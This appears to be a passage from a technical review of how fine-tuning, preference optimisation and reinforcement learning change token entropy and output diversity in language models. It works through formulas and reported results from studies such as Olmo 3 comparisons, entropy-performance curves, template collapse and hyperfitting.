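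The further fall was smaller with iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences about the updated model's own outputs, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh outputs expose the model to possibilities a fixed set leaves out. The result for PPO is evidence against this explanation. Although the paper groups PPO with DPO as an offline method, PPO also trains on outputs the model generates during training, and it lowered the branching factor as much as ordinary DPO did.

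All of these stage figures come from the story-writing task, which used only 11 plots and is too narrow to support a general ranking of SFT, DPO and PPO.

### Training data and the Olmo 3 models

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether training data, as well as training method, affects output diversity. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, creative writing and questions about values. For each prompt they drew 16 outputs at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Because they measured diversity rather than entropy, their results are only indirect evidence about why entropy falls.

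The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | Not used | Not used | 93% |

The researchers link the difference in when Think and Instruct lose diversity to their training data. Think's SFT examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas Instruct's came from a broader set of sources and left out the reasoning.

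But the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model. Average diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level by then, and Instruct's SFT raised it to 62%. The 38% loss from base to Instruct after SFT is therefore the net result of a larger drop during Think's SFT and a partial recovery during Instruct's.

For summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset, the diversity score fell from 0.451 for the base model to 0.090 after Think's SFT, rose to 0.282 after Instruct's SFT, and fell to 0.083 after Instruct's DPO. The second round of SFT increased diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks. The exceptions were instruction following and WildBench, a set of difficult user requests.

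This is strong evidence that SFT does not always reduce diversity, but weaker evidence that the number of source models caused the increase. The two datasets also differed in subject matter and format, and the second round started from a model that had already lost most of its diversity, which left more room for an increase.

Instruct had more diversity left than Think when DPO began, but that does not fully explain its larger loss, since DPO removed 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity and only 11% of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's preferred and rejected outputs were both already close to what the model would usually write, so training on them had little effect. In standard DPO, the update from one pair is proportional to

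σ(r_rejected − r_preferred) · [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

π is the probability the model gives to an output, and r is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has changed since DPO began. The function σ turns the difference between the two values of r into a number between 0 and 1, and ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that raises each log-probability fastest. At the first step nothing has changed, so both values of r are zero and σ is ½ for every pair, however narrow the model already is. The term in square brackets could still be small if the two outputs are nearly identical, but that depends on the pairs as well as the model. Think and Instruct used different pairs, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

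Think reasons before it answers, which could also have reduced its diversity, even though the researchers scored only the final answers. To test this, they gave Think an empty reasoning section, which made it answer directly. They concluded that diversity did not recover on any task, but their figures show increases in summarisation. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity was 0.161 with reasoning and 0.323 without it, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also rose on both sets of news summaries. Quality fell sharply in summarisation, so the added variety may come from worse summaries. Diversity changed little on mathematics and most open-ended tasks, so the reasoning format is unlikely to explain the loss there.

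Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity among all 16 outputs and again among only the correct ones. When they counted only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained in instruction following, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% in two programming tests. Most of the measured loss in programming therefore came from a smaller variety of wrong answers. A fall in entropy on such tasks could have the same harmless cause, so an analyst should compare the two models' accuracy before calling it a loss.

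RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but improved less. Its versions answered 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Its high diversity is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning could replace SFT and DPO without a loss of accuracy.

### Separating method, data and starting point

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints gives much stronger evidence of what caused a fall in entropy than comparing a base model with a finished chat model. If a single stage of training turned one checkpoint into the next, and both were measured with the same prompts and settings, that stage caused the difference. The difference reflects the whole stage, including its method, data, amount of training and starting model. For example, Think's SFT used more than ten times as many examples as its DPO used pairs, so a larger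 effect from SFT could partly reflect more training.

The order of the stages also affects how much diversity each one appears to remove. If two stages each removed half of the remaining diversity, the first would remove 50% of the original amount and the second only 25%. All of these models went through SFT before DPO, so measuring losses against the base model makes SFT's effect look larger relative to DPO's. Measuring each loss against the preceding checkpoint corrects for this, but it can't show what DPO would have done if applied directly to the base model.

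Swapping the preference data between the Olmo 3 versions would show whether the loss of diversity during DPO comes from that data or from the earlier training. Researchers could take the Think and Instruct checkpoints after SFT and train one copy of each on Think's preference pairs and another on Instruct's, keeping the number of pairs and the training settings the same. The earlier training would be responsible if the loss depended on which checkpoint was used, and the preference data would be responsible if it depended on which pairs were used. For SFT, the missing comparison is a base model trained directly on Instruct's data, without Think's SFT first.

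Chat templates may also contribute to the fall that Yang and colleagues measured, because only the tuned models received them. The researchers suspect that tuning lowers entropy mainly by steering models towards stock openings that are followed by predictable text, and a template could trigger those openings.

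## Reading entropy during reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model generates new solutions throughout training, and developers usually log their average token entropy. This average often falls steeply in the first few hundred steps. It can help detect trouble in training, but it does not reliably indicate accuracy or variety.

### How one rewarded token changes entropy

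GRPO credits each token in a solution with an advantage, which is the solution's reward minus the average reward in its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions to a problem are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0, each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on training.

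When the model draws token y with advantage A, one training step changes the logit of each token v at that position by

Δz_v = ηA · (1[v = y] − p_v)

Here η is the step size, and 1[v = y] equals 1 for the drawn token and 0 for all others. A positive advantage raises the drawn token's logit and lowers the rest in proportion to their probabilities.

The earlier distribution of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 has an entropy of 1.75 bits. With ηA set to 0.5, which is far larger than in real training, an update after drawing the first token raises that token's probability to 0.585 and lowers entropy to 1.61 bits. An update after drawing the third token instead raises that token's probability from 0.125 to 0.21 and raises entropy to 1.87 bits. A negative advantage has the opposite effects, so penalising a rare token in a wrong solution also lowers entropy.

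Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived a formula for small steps:

ΔH ≈ −ηA · (S_y − Σ_v p_v S_v), where S_v = p_v (H + ln p_v)

The score S_v is positive if the token's probability exceeds exp(−H), which is 0.297 in this example. In bits, the formula gives an entropy change per unit of ηA of −0.24 for the first token, +0.20 for the second and +0.29 for the third or fourth.

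Comparing a token's probability with exp(−H) is a good rule of thumb, but the average score in the formula shifts the threshold slightly. With probabilities of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, exp(−H) is 0.343, just below the second token's probability, so the rule predicts that rewarding that token lowers entropy. Entropy instead rises slightly, because the same step lowers the logit of the most likely token more than that of the third.

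### Why entropy usually falls

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) reached the same formula in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* and called an update's predicted effect on entropy its polarity. Polarity closely tracked measured entropy changes during training, and a small fraction of updates accounted for much of the total effect. They argue that entropy falls more easily than it rises because the model draws likely tokens more often.

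That argument is incomplete, because Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that the effects cancel out if every drawn token has the same advantage. With two tokens at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, 90% of draws lower entropy by 0.057 bits per unit of ηA and 10% raise it by 0.51 bits, so the average change is zero. Entropy falls steadily only if likely tokens also tend to earn higher rewards.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this condition as a covariance:

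ΔH(s) ≈ −η · Cov( ln π(a|s), π(a|s) · A(s, a) )

π(a|s) is the probability of token a in context s, and A(s, a) is the average advantage of solutions that continue with that token. The covariance is over tokens drawn from the model.

Suppose that solutions in the four-token example succeed 60% of the time when the model draws the first token, 40% when it draws the second and 20% when it draws the third or fourth. The overall success rate is 45%, so the advantages, before dividing by the standard deviation, are 0.15, −0.05, −0.25 and −0.25. The covariance is +0.039 bits, so entropy falls. If the success rates were 20%, 40%, 60% and 60% instead, the covariance would be −0.039 bits and entropy would rise. Averaging the single-token formula over the model's draws gives exactly this covariance, so the 2026 papers refine Cui and colleagues' account by showing what each drawn token contributes.

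The covariance is also related to varentropy. Any small change in the logits changes entropy by about −Cov(ln π, Δz), and the earlier formula for temperature is the special case in which this covariance equals the varentropy. Reinforcement learning can change the logits in other ways, but varentropy still limits the effect on entropy, because the covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations of ln π and Δz. A small logit change of a given size can therefore change entropy only slightly at a position with low varentropy.

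The proof of the covariance formula assumes that each token in each context has its own adjustable logit. Real models share parameters across contexts, so an update in one context affects others. Cui and colleagues checked the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B and treating each complete solution as a single action. The covariance and the fall in entropy per step followed similar curves. The covariance started large and then declined, but it stayed positive throughout. It was higher for easier problems, on which the model's likely solutions are more often correct.

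*UloRL* (2025) tested the role of likely tokens by excluding from training the tokens in correct solutions that already had very high probabilities. Entropy then rose during training in all three models tested, whereas it had gradually fallen in the baseline. This fits the formula, since the excluded updates would mostly have lowered entropy.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a feedback loop in which rewarding successful attempts lowers entropy, so the model explores less and training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. The first step holds only if the successful attempts were already likely, although the guide treats it as true by definition. If early successes come from rare tokens, rewarding them can raise entropy before the loop begins.

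### The entropy–performance curve

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming tasks. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

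In these runs, validation accuracy R and entropy H followed the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are fitted separately for each model and dataset. H is the entropy per token averaged over outputs, so exp(H) is the branching factor and accuracy rises in a straight line as it falls. Suppose a is 30 percentage points and b is 70. Accuracy is 20.5% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 36.8% at 0.1 nats. At zero entropy it reaches b − a, or 40%, so a model at 0.1 nats has only 3.2 points left to gain.

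For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, and its coefficients a and b changed smoothly with model size.

The researchers conclude that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left to lose. The fit alone is weak evidence that entropy limits accuracy, because both change quickly at first and then level off, so a simple curve could relate them even if neither limited the other.

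Better evidence comes from two methods that keep entropy higher by limiting updates on tokens that contribute strongly to the covariance. Clip-Cov blocks updates for a small random selection of these tokens, while KL-Cov penalises changes at the tokens with the largest contributions. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), an open-source training library's page on these methods, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the baseline's plateau. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was also higher with KL-Cov than with the baseline, at 40.6% compared with 38.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52.2% compared with 45.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

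The original curve would predict lower accuracy at higher entropy, so it does not set a fixed ceiling for a model. Cui and colleagues also warn that the curve may not be universal, because studies using other models or solutions from other sources found different entropy patterns.

Higher entropy doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared several algorithms on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that ranking them by final accuracy did not match ranking them by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of problems in the MATH500 mathematics benchmark with greedy decoding.

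The rankings also depended on how many attempts each model was allowed. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had the highest greedy accuracy at 77.2%. But when only one of 64 attempts had to be correct, DAPO scored 92.6%, behind KL-Cov at 94.0% and another method, EP-GRPO, at 94.8%. To check whether low entropy has removed useful alternatives, an analyst should measure accuracy over repeated attempts as well as single ones.

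### Training on the high-entropy minority

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* measured entropy across more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. It was below 0.01 nats at about half the positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. Among tokens that appeared more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which the researchers interpret as forks between lines of reasoning. Those with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

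The researchers then trained Qwen3 base models on only the forks. In each batch, they ranked all positions by the entropy of the model being trained and kept only the updates from the top 20%. The comparison runs used DAPO on all tokens with the same settings. Accuracy is the average of 16 attempts per problem at temperature 1. AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year.

| Base model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average length (tokens) |
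|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3% | 25.4% | 53.7% | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 54.2% | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2% | 38.1% | 61.4% | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.4% | 42.9% | 64.4% | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8% | 45.6% | 66.6% | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.5% | 56.7% | 70.7% | 7,227 |

Training on only the 80% of positions with the lowest entropy made performance much worse, which is good evidence that most of the useful learning occurred at high-entropy positions. The evidence that discarding the other positions improves a model is weaker. The largest gain, 11 points on AIME 2025, amounts to about three problems. The models trained on the top 20% also wrote solutions that were 24% to 61% longer, and the extra room to reason may explain their higher scores.

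The update formula makes the result less surprising. If two tokens share nearly all the probability and the entropy is 0.01 nats, the more likely one has a probability of about 0.999. Drawing that token changes its logit by only about 0.001 · ηA, so most low-entropy positions would have contributed little to training. But when the model draws a rare token at one of these positions, that token's logit changes by almost the full ηA. Discarding low-entropy positions also removes these large updates, including the penalties on rare tokens in wrong solutions, which may be one reason discarding them helped.

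Mostly the same positions had the highest entropy before and after training. In text that the trained 14-billion-parameter model wrote, 86.67% of the positions in its top 20% by entropy were also in the base model's top 20%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Entropy tended to rise most at positions where it was already high, so the fall in entropy that Cui and colleagues found is not inevitable.

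DAPO may have contributed to that rise. GRPO limits how far one batch can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its previous value, so a token at 0.01 can reach about 0.012. DAPO raises this limit to 1.28 times, a technique called clip-higher. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that clip-higher blocks fewer rewarded rare tokens.

### Rare tokens and changes of direction

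In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a different set of tokens at high-entropy positions in text from Qwen3-14B-Base at the first step of training. The 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly common mathematical terms, such as "sqrt" and "times", and formatting symbols, such as line breaks. Words that signal a change of direction, including "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", were frequent among the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability.

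The two findings are compatible because entropy describes all the possible tokens at a position, while probability describes only the token drawn there. A line break can come at a position with many plausible continuations, and "Wait" can be a rare draw at a position where another token had most of the probability. The studies also selected tokens differently. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* averaged entropy for each word over text from a finished reasoning model, whereas Huang and colleagues looked at individual tokens from a base model. It is therefore unjustified to call every high-entropy position a fork in the reasoning without reading the text.

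A model can also change direction in its solution at a low-entropy position. Huang and colleagues found that after 256 steps of GRPO, "wait", "however" and similar words were concentrated at low-entropy positions, where the model gave them high probability. They interpret this as a loss of exploration, since the words had become habits. Such words may still redirect the solution, so an analyst who looks only at high-entropy positions would miss those changes.

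Huang and colleagues also repeated the top-20% method alongside other methods. "Off-policy" training uses each batch of solutions for several updates, while in "on-policy" training the model writes new solutions before every update. The figures are each method's best average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, off-policy | 51.1% | 47.3% |
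| Clip-higher, off-policy | 56.2% | 51.5% |
| Top 20% by entropy, off-policy | 55.9% | 51.5% |
| GRPO, on-policy | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| Top 20% by entropy, on-policy | 57.5% | 50.7% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus, on-policy | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Lp-Reg, on-policy | 60.2% | 52.5% |

In the replication, the top-20% method was clearly better than off-policy GRPO but no better than clip-higher, the closest match to the original study's DAPO baseline. With on-policy training, its advantage over GRPO almost disappeared for the 14-billion-parameter model. The replication limited solutions to 8,192 tokens, whereas in the original study the 14-billion-parameter model trained on the top 20% averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME. The shorter limit could have removed a gain that depended on long solutions.

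Huang and colleagues' own method, Lp-Reg, reduces the penalty on rare tokens in wrong solutions, but only for tokens at least 2% as likely as the most likely token at that position. Removing this cut-off made entropy rise sharply and accuracy collapse. Protecting the highest-entropy 1% of tokens instead of the lowest-probability 1% did not improve performance, and entropy fell after an initial spike.

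### When outputs stop depending on the prompt

Entropy can stay high while a model stops adapting its reasoning to the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They studied agents, models that act over several turns, on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, navigation and web shopping. They divided the entropy of the reasoning Z over all prompts X into two parts:

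H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Ordinary entropy monitoring measures H(Z | X), the uncertainty about the reasoning Z that remains once the prompt X is known. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much information the reasoning contains about which prompt produced it.

Suppose four prompts are equally common, and the model has four equally likely lines of reasoning for each, with none shared between prompts. H(Z | X) and the mutual information are then both 2 bits. If training leaves the model with the same four equally likely lines of reasoning for every prompt, the mutual information falls to zero, but H(Z | X) is still 2 bits and the entropy curve would stay flat throughout.

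To detect this, the researchers computed the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch, then measured retrieval accuracy, which is how often the true prompt gave the highest probability. With 64 prompts, retrieval accuracy would be about 1.6% if the reasoning were unrelated to the prompt. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B without their proposed remedy, retrieval accuracy fell before task performance did.

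According to the paper, template collapse can occur while entropy stays stable, but entropy spiked in the run plotted without the remedy. An analyst watching only for a fall in entropy would have missed the problem, though the spike was visible. Across runs with different training settings, the best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while entropy's correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information tracked success better than entropy did, but too weakly to replace measuring success directly.

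Wang, Gui and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. These prompts provide little information about which reasoning works, but the entropy bonus and the penalty for moving away from the starting model still affect the update. Both can keep the output varied without making it depend on the prompt. The researchers split the prompts into quarters by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate run on each. Task performance and mutual information were lower in the runs with less varied rewards. Training only on prompts with more varied rewards raised the best success rate on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%, but made little or no difference on some other tasks.

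### What an entropy curve can warn of

A steep early fall in entropy is a warning that the model may soon generate nearly identical solutions to each problem, which leaves GRPO little to compare. With eight attempts per problem, all eight get the same result in only 0.8% of groups if the model solves the problem half the time, but in 92% if it solves it 99% of the time. Logging the share of groups with both correct and wrong solutions shows directly how much training signal remains. If entropy falls while accuracy rises and plenty of groups are still mixed, the model may only be learning.

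A sudden rise in entropy also needs checking, because it can mean that the model has started to produce irrelevant tokens. Huang and colleagues give this explanation for why their entropy bonus cut the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 48.6% to 23.3%. The bonus increased the probability of words with no place in the solution, such as "cost" and "fine". Some occurrences of "wait" came at positions with an entropy above 10. In nats, that is equivalent to more than 22,000 equally likely tokens, so these occurrences are hardly evidence that the model was reconsidering its approach.

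Other ways of raising entropy have limits too. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling at a higher temperature during training delays the fall in entropy but does not prevent it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that training only on updates predicted to raise entropy preserved it but weakened learning. Training only on updates predicted to lower entropy improved reward early on, then reduced exploration. ProRL's token entropy rose while its final answers became more alike, so even when training succeeds, the added entropy may be in the wording.

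In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, a method designed to preserve entropy, fell from 60.8% accuracy on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its outputs grew until they reached the length limit, and the share that gave an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every attempt failed, the model had no difference in reward to learn from in most updates, and it never recovered. Output length and the share of properly formatted answers would have shown this failure more directly than entropy.

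The prompts used to measure entropy also affect the curve. Cui and colleagues computed entropy on each batch of training prompts, and many developers discard prompts on which all attempts succeed or all fail. As the model improves, more easy prompts drop out, which could raise average entropy even if entropy on each prompt stayed the same. Measuring entropy at regular intervals on a fixed set of prompts, with unchanged sampling settings, avoids this problem.

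## Detecting collapse after training on narrow or self-generated text

Token entropy can fall close to zero when supervised fine-tuning repeats a small dataset many times. Entropy can also fall a little further in each round when a model trains on its own output. Either pattern may indicate collapse, but entropy alone is not a reliable sign of it, because very low entropy can accompany less repetitive text, and some measures of entropy rise while the vocabulary shrinks.

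### Learning from one observed token

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss −ln p(y), where y is the token in the training text. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the target "one-hot", meaning the observed token has probability 1 and every other token has 0. One training step changes the logits in the same way as the reinforcement learning update for a token with an advantage of 1. But in SFT y comes from the training text, so the model may have given it a low probability.

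Suppose a model is trained repeatedly on y, the third token in the distribution 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, with a step size of 0.5. Over the first two steps, entropy rises from 1.75 to 1.90 bits as probability moves from the most likely token to y. The third step lowers entropy to 1.84 bits, and further steps bring it towards zero.

The outcome is different if the same context appears with several continuations. If token v follows the context a fraction f_v of the time and the model gives it probability p_v, the average change in its logit is proportional to f_v − p_v, which is zero once the two match. Training on varied data can therefore raise or lower the model's entropy towards that of the data. However, a long context usually occurs only once in a training set, and the loss is then minimised only by giving the observed next token a probability of 1. A model can get close to this when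 trained for many epochs on a small dataset. At an average training loss of 0.01 nats per token, the geometric mean probability of the observed tokens is about 99%.

This helps to reconcile two claims about SFT. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that cross-entropy reduces diversity by pushing a model along the single labelled path. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that ordinary SFT moved diversity towards that of the target data, whether the model started too narrow or too varied. They tested four models on three surveys and a collection of programs.

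The collision ratio is the probability that two independent responses from the model are the same, divided by that probability for the target data. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow. If four answers are equally common in the target data, two responses match 25% of the time. If the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, two of its responses match 52% of the time, so the ratio is 2.1.

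Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in diversity shrinks to zero as the model's loss on the whole population of responses approaches its lowest possible value. This guarantee does not cover a model that has memorised a small sample, because its training loss can be near zero while its loss on the population is high.

Changing the training target can prevent entropy from reaching zero. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) considers targets that give weight γ to the observed token and spread the rest over another distribution. If γ is 0.9 and the rest follows the original four-token distribution, even unlimited repetition would leave 0.55 bits of entropy.

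Other changes to the loss can lower entropy further. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) weights each update by the probability the model already gives to the observed token, which reinforces the model's existing preferences. *PriFT* (2026) measured token entropy on 64 held-out samples and found that DFT left a large fraction of tokens with near-zero entropy. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found only modest differences in entropy between training methods for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although DFT more often resulted in lower entropy. The second study averaged entropy over each output, which can hide an increase in near-certain tokens.

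### Entropy peaks and lost alternatives

In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied which alternatives a model has before fine-tuning and which it loses. They examined base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on general instructions, programming and mathematics. After keeping the 30 most likely tokens at each position and rescaling their probabilities, they found peaks in the distribution of entropy near ln 1, ln 2, ln 3, ln 4, ln 5 and ln 10 nats. A choice among k equally likely tokens has an entropy of ln k.

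To identify positions where the leading tokens were about equally likely, they also computed collision entropy, −ln Σp². It gives more weight to likely tokens than ordinary entropy does, and the two are equal only if all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely. The exponential of each entropy is an effective number of tokens. They counted a position as a "plateau" of order k if the effective number from ordinary entropy was within 0.3 of k and the effective number from collision entropy was more than 95% as large.

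Arithmetic explains some of the low-order pattern. If the effective number of tokens is 2.5, the ratio can't exceed about 93%, so nearly uniform positions must cluster near 2 and 3. The data show how common such positions are. The peak near 10 is more informative because values between whole numbers are possible there. It came largely from positions where the next token could be any digit from 0 to 9.

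The tokens in a plateau don't always differ in meaning. In one plateau of order 4, the equally likely tokens were plus and minus signs, each with and without a leading space.

Plateaus of orders 1 to 5 were generally more common in the instruction-tuned models, but the trend weakened or reversed at higher orders. However, comparing base and tuned versions does not isolate the effect of SFT.

Wang, Bi and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 general instructions, then measured next-token probabilities on mathematics solutions written by the base models. They looked at alternative tokens to which the base model had given a probability of at least 5%. Ordinary SFT lowered the probability of between 3.7% and 13.3% of these tokens to below 0.1%, and DFT did the same to about 70%. Because the text is fixed, these losses can't come from the fine-tuned models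 generating different contexts.

The paper's own method, LP-SFT, adds a penalty that preserves the relative probabilities of the base model's leading alternatives. It cut the share of lost alternatives to between 0.8% and 1.8%. The penalty does not hold the alternatives' total probability constant, so they can still be lost.

Qwen3-14B solved 87.6% of MATH-500 problems within 16 attempts after LP-SFT, compared with 81.0% after ordinary SFT and 89.4% for the base model. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer after LP-SFT (42.0%) than after ordinary SFT (45.8%), so preserving alternatives does not always make correct solutions easier to reach.

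### Hyperfitting

Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, deliberately trained models on a small dataset until they had almost memorised it and the loss was near zero. The dataset contained 2,000 passages of 256 tokens each from a fiction collection. The researchers trained for 20 epochs, or complete passes through the data, with eight passages per update, making 5,000 updates in total. They updated all of each model's parameters, with a small learning rate of 0.000001 and no weight decay, a common form of regularisation.

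They then tested the models on 300 other texts, 100 each from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. On these texts, Llama 3.1 8B's average token entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the average probability of its most likely token rose from 48.4% to 74.4%. Perplexity, the exponential of log loss, rose from 13.1 to 103.

The entropies are probably in bits, since a perplexity of 13.1 corresponds to a log loss of 3.71 bits, close to the original entropy. After training, log loss was 6.69 bits and entropy was only 1.46, so the model had become far too confident about human text. In one football passage, it gave almost no probability to "Manchester" but then gave 92.8% to "United", although neither word appeared in its training set.

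Training made the model much worse by the usual measures of prediction, but its long outputs improved. Carlsson and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of a text and used greedy decoding to generate the next 224. People then compared the result with the original continuation. The table shows how often they preferred the model's version or judged it equally good, followed by the share of distinct tokens in the last 96.

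| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampled | Hyperfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9%; 17.0% | 21.1%; 28.2% | 34.3%; 60.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1%; 32.2% | 35.6%; 49.7% | 45.2%; 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6%; 34.5% | 38.5%; 57.0% | 42.9%; 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4%; 50.6% | Not tested | 52.4%; 61.6% |

In the human texts, 73.8% of tokens were distinct. The original models often repeated themselves under greedy decoding, and hyperfitting removed much of this repetition.

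Copying from the training set does not explain the improvement. Fewer than 2% of the hyperfitted models' texts shared a sequence of more than ten tokens with the training data. Blocking longer copied sequences lowered Llama 3.1 8B's preference score only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

These results concern repetition within a text and do not show that the model can write many different texts for one prompt. Greedy decoding produces only one text per prompt. Carlsson and colleagues warn that even ordinary sampling from a hyperfitted model may give nearly the same output each time, so the model could write varied sentences within a text and still have lost diversity across texts.

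Lowering the temperature of the original model would also reduce entropy, but it would leave the most likely token unchanged. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared a hyperfitted TinyLlama with the original at a temperature of 0.59, chosen so that both had an entropy of about 0.87 nats per token. The share of distinct tokens was 39.7% in the cooled model's text and 68.4% in the hyperfitted model's. With greedy decoding, cooling could hardly have changed the text, so the more informative result is that the hyperfitted model had a different top token from the original at 43% of steps.

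Li and colleagues also checked whether hyperfitting favours the same words in every context. They found the 500 tokens whose rank had improved most, calculated the average change in their logits, and added a fraction of that change to the original model. This made repetition worse, so hyperfitting must change the ranking differently in different contexts.

The training data did not fully determine which tokens became favourites. Carlsson and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 again on the same 2,000 passages with the same random seed, once with two passages swapped and once with all of them shuffled. The resulting models disagreed on about 30% of their top predictions. A repeat with the same order would show how much disagreement comes from small numerical differences between runs. Before attributing a new favourite token to a dataset's content, an analyst should check that it reappears when the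 order changes.

### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

When a model trains on text it wrote, any habit in that text can become stronger in the next round. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a loop. In each round, a model continues the same openings from human documents, each 64 tokens long by default. The researchers fine-tune the model on the openings and continuations together, then use the new model to write the next set of continuations.

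One study measured collapse from next-token probabilities, using the share of predictions with one nearly certain token and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Over successive rounds of training, probability became concentrated on fewer tokens, and accuracy at choosing sensible continuations fell. Fine-tuning on the documents that surprised the model least made the decline worse.

A Gini coefficient computed over the whole vocabulary is a poor substitute for entropy. With 32,000 possible tokens, it rises only from 0.9969 when 100 tokens share all the probability equally to 0.99997 when one token is certain, while entropy falls from 6.64 bits to zero.

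Gambetta and colleagues also note that repeated fine-tuning on the same human documents can produce similar effects. Attributing these effects to self-generated data therefore requires a control trained on human text for the same number of rounds.

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own text for six rounds. In each round, the model wrote two documents on each of 40 topics, and Mitchell trained it on 40 of the 80. After the first round, the standard deviation of the documents' average token entropy fell from 2.17 to 0.13 bits, a factor of about 17.

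The spread before that fall mainly reflected how familiar the model was with each topic. Scores were almost constant within a topic, differed by up to 7 bits between topics, and had no significant correlation with a separate measure of variety in the text. The first round could therefore have produced such a large fall by removing the differences in familiarity, without making the documents much more alike.

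The separate measure was an entropy estimate that Kontoyiannis and colleagues introduced in 1998, which requires only the text:

Ĥ = n log₂ n / Σ Λ_i

Here n is the number of words, and Λ_i is the length of the shortest word sequence starting at word i that has not appeared earlier. Repeated phrases make these sequences longer and lower the estimate. By the sixth round, the estimate was 0.79 bits per word for the model trained on randomly chosen documents. For the 1,500 words that Mitchell scored, this means the average Λ_i was about 13 words, so the documents had become very repetitive.

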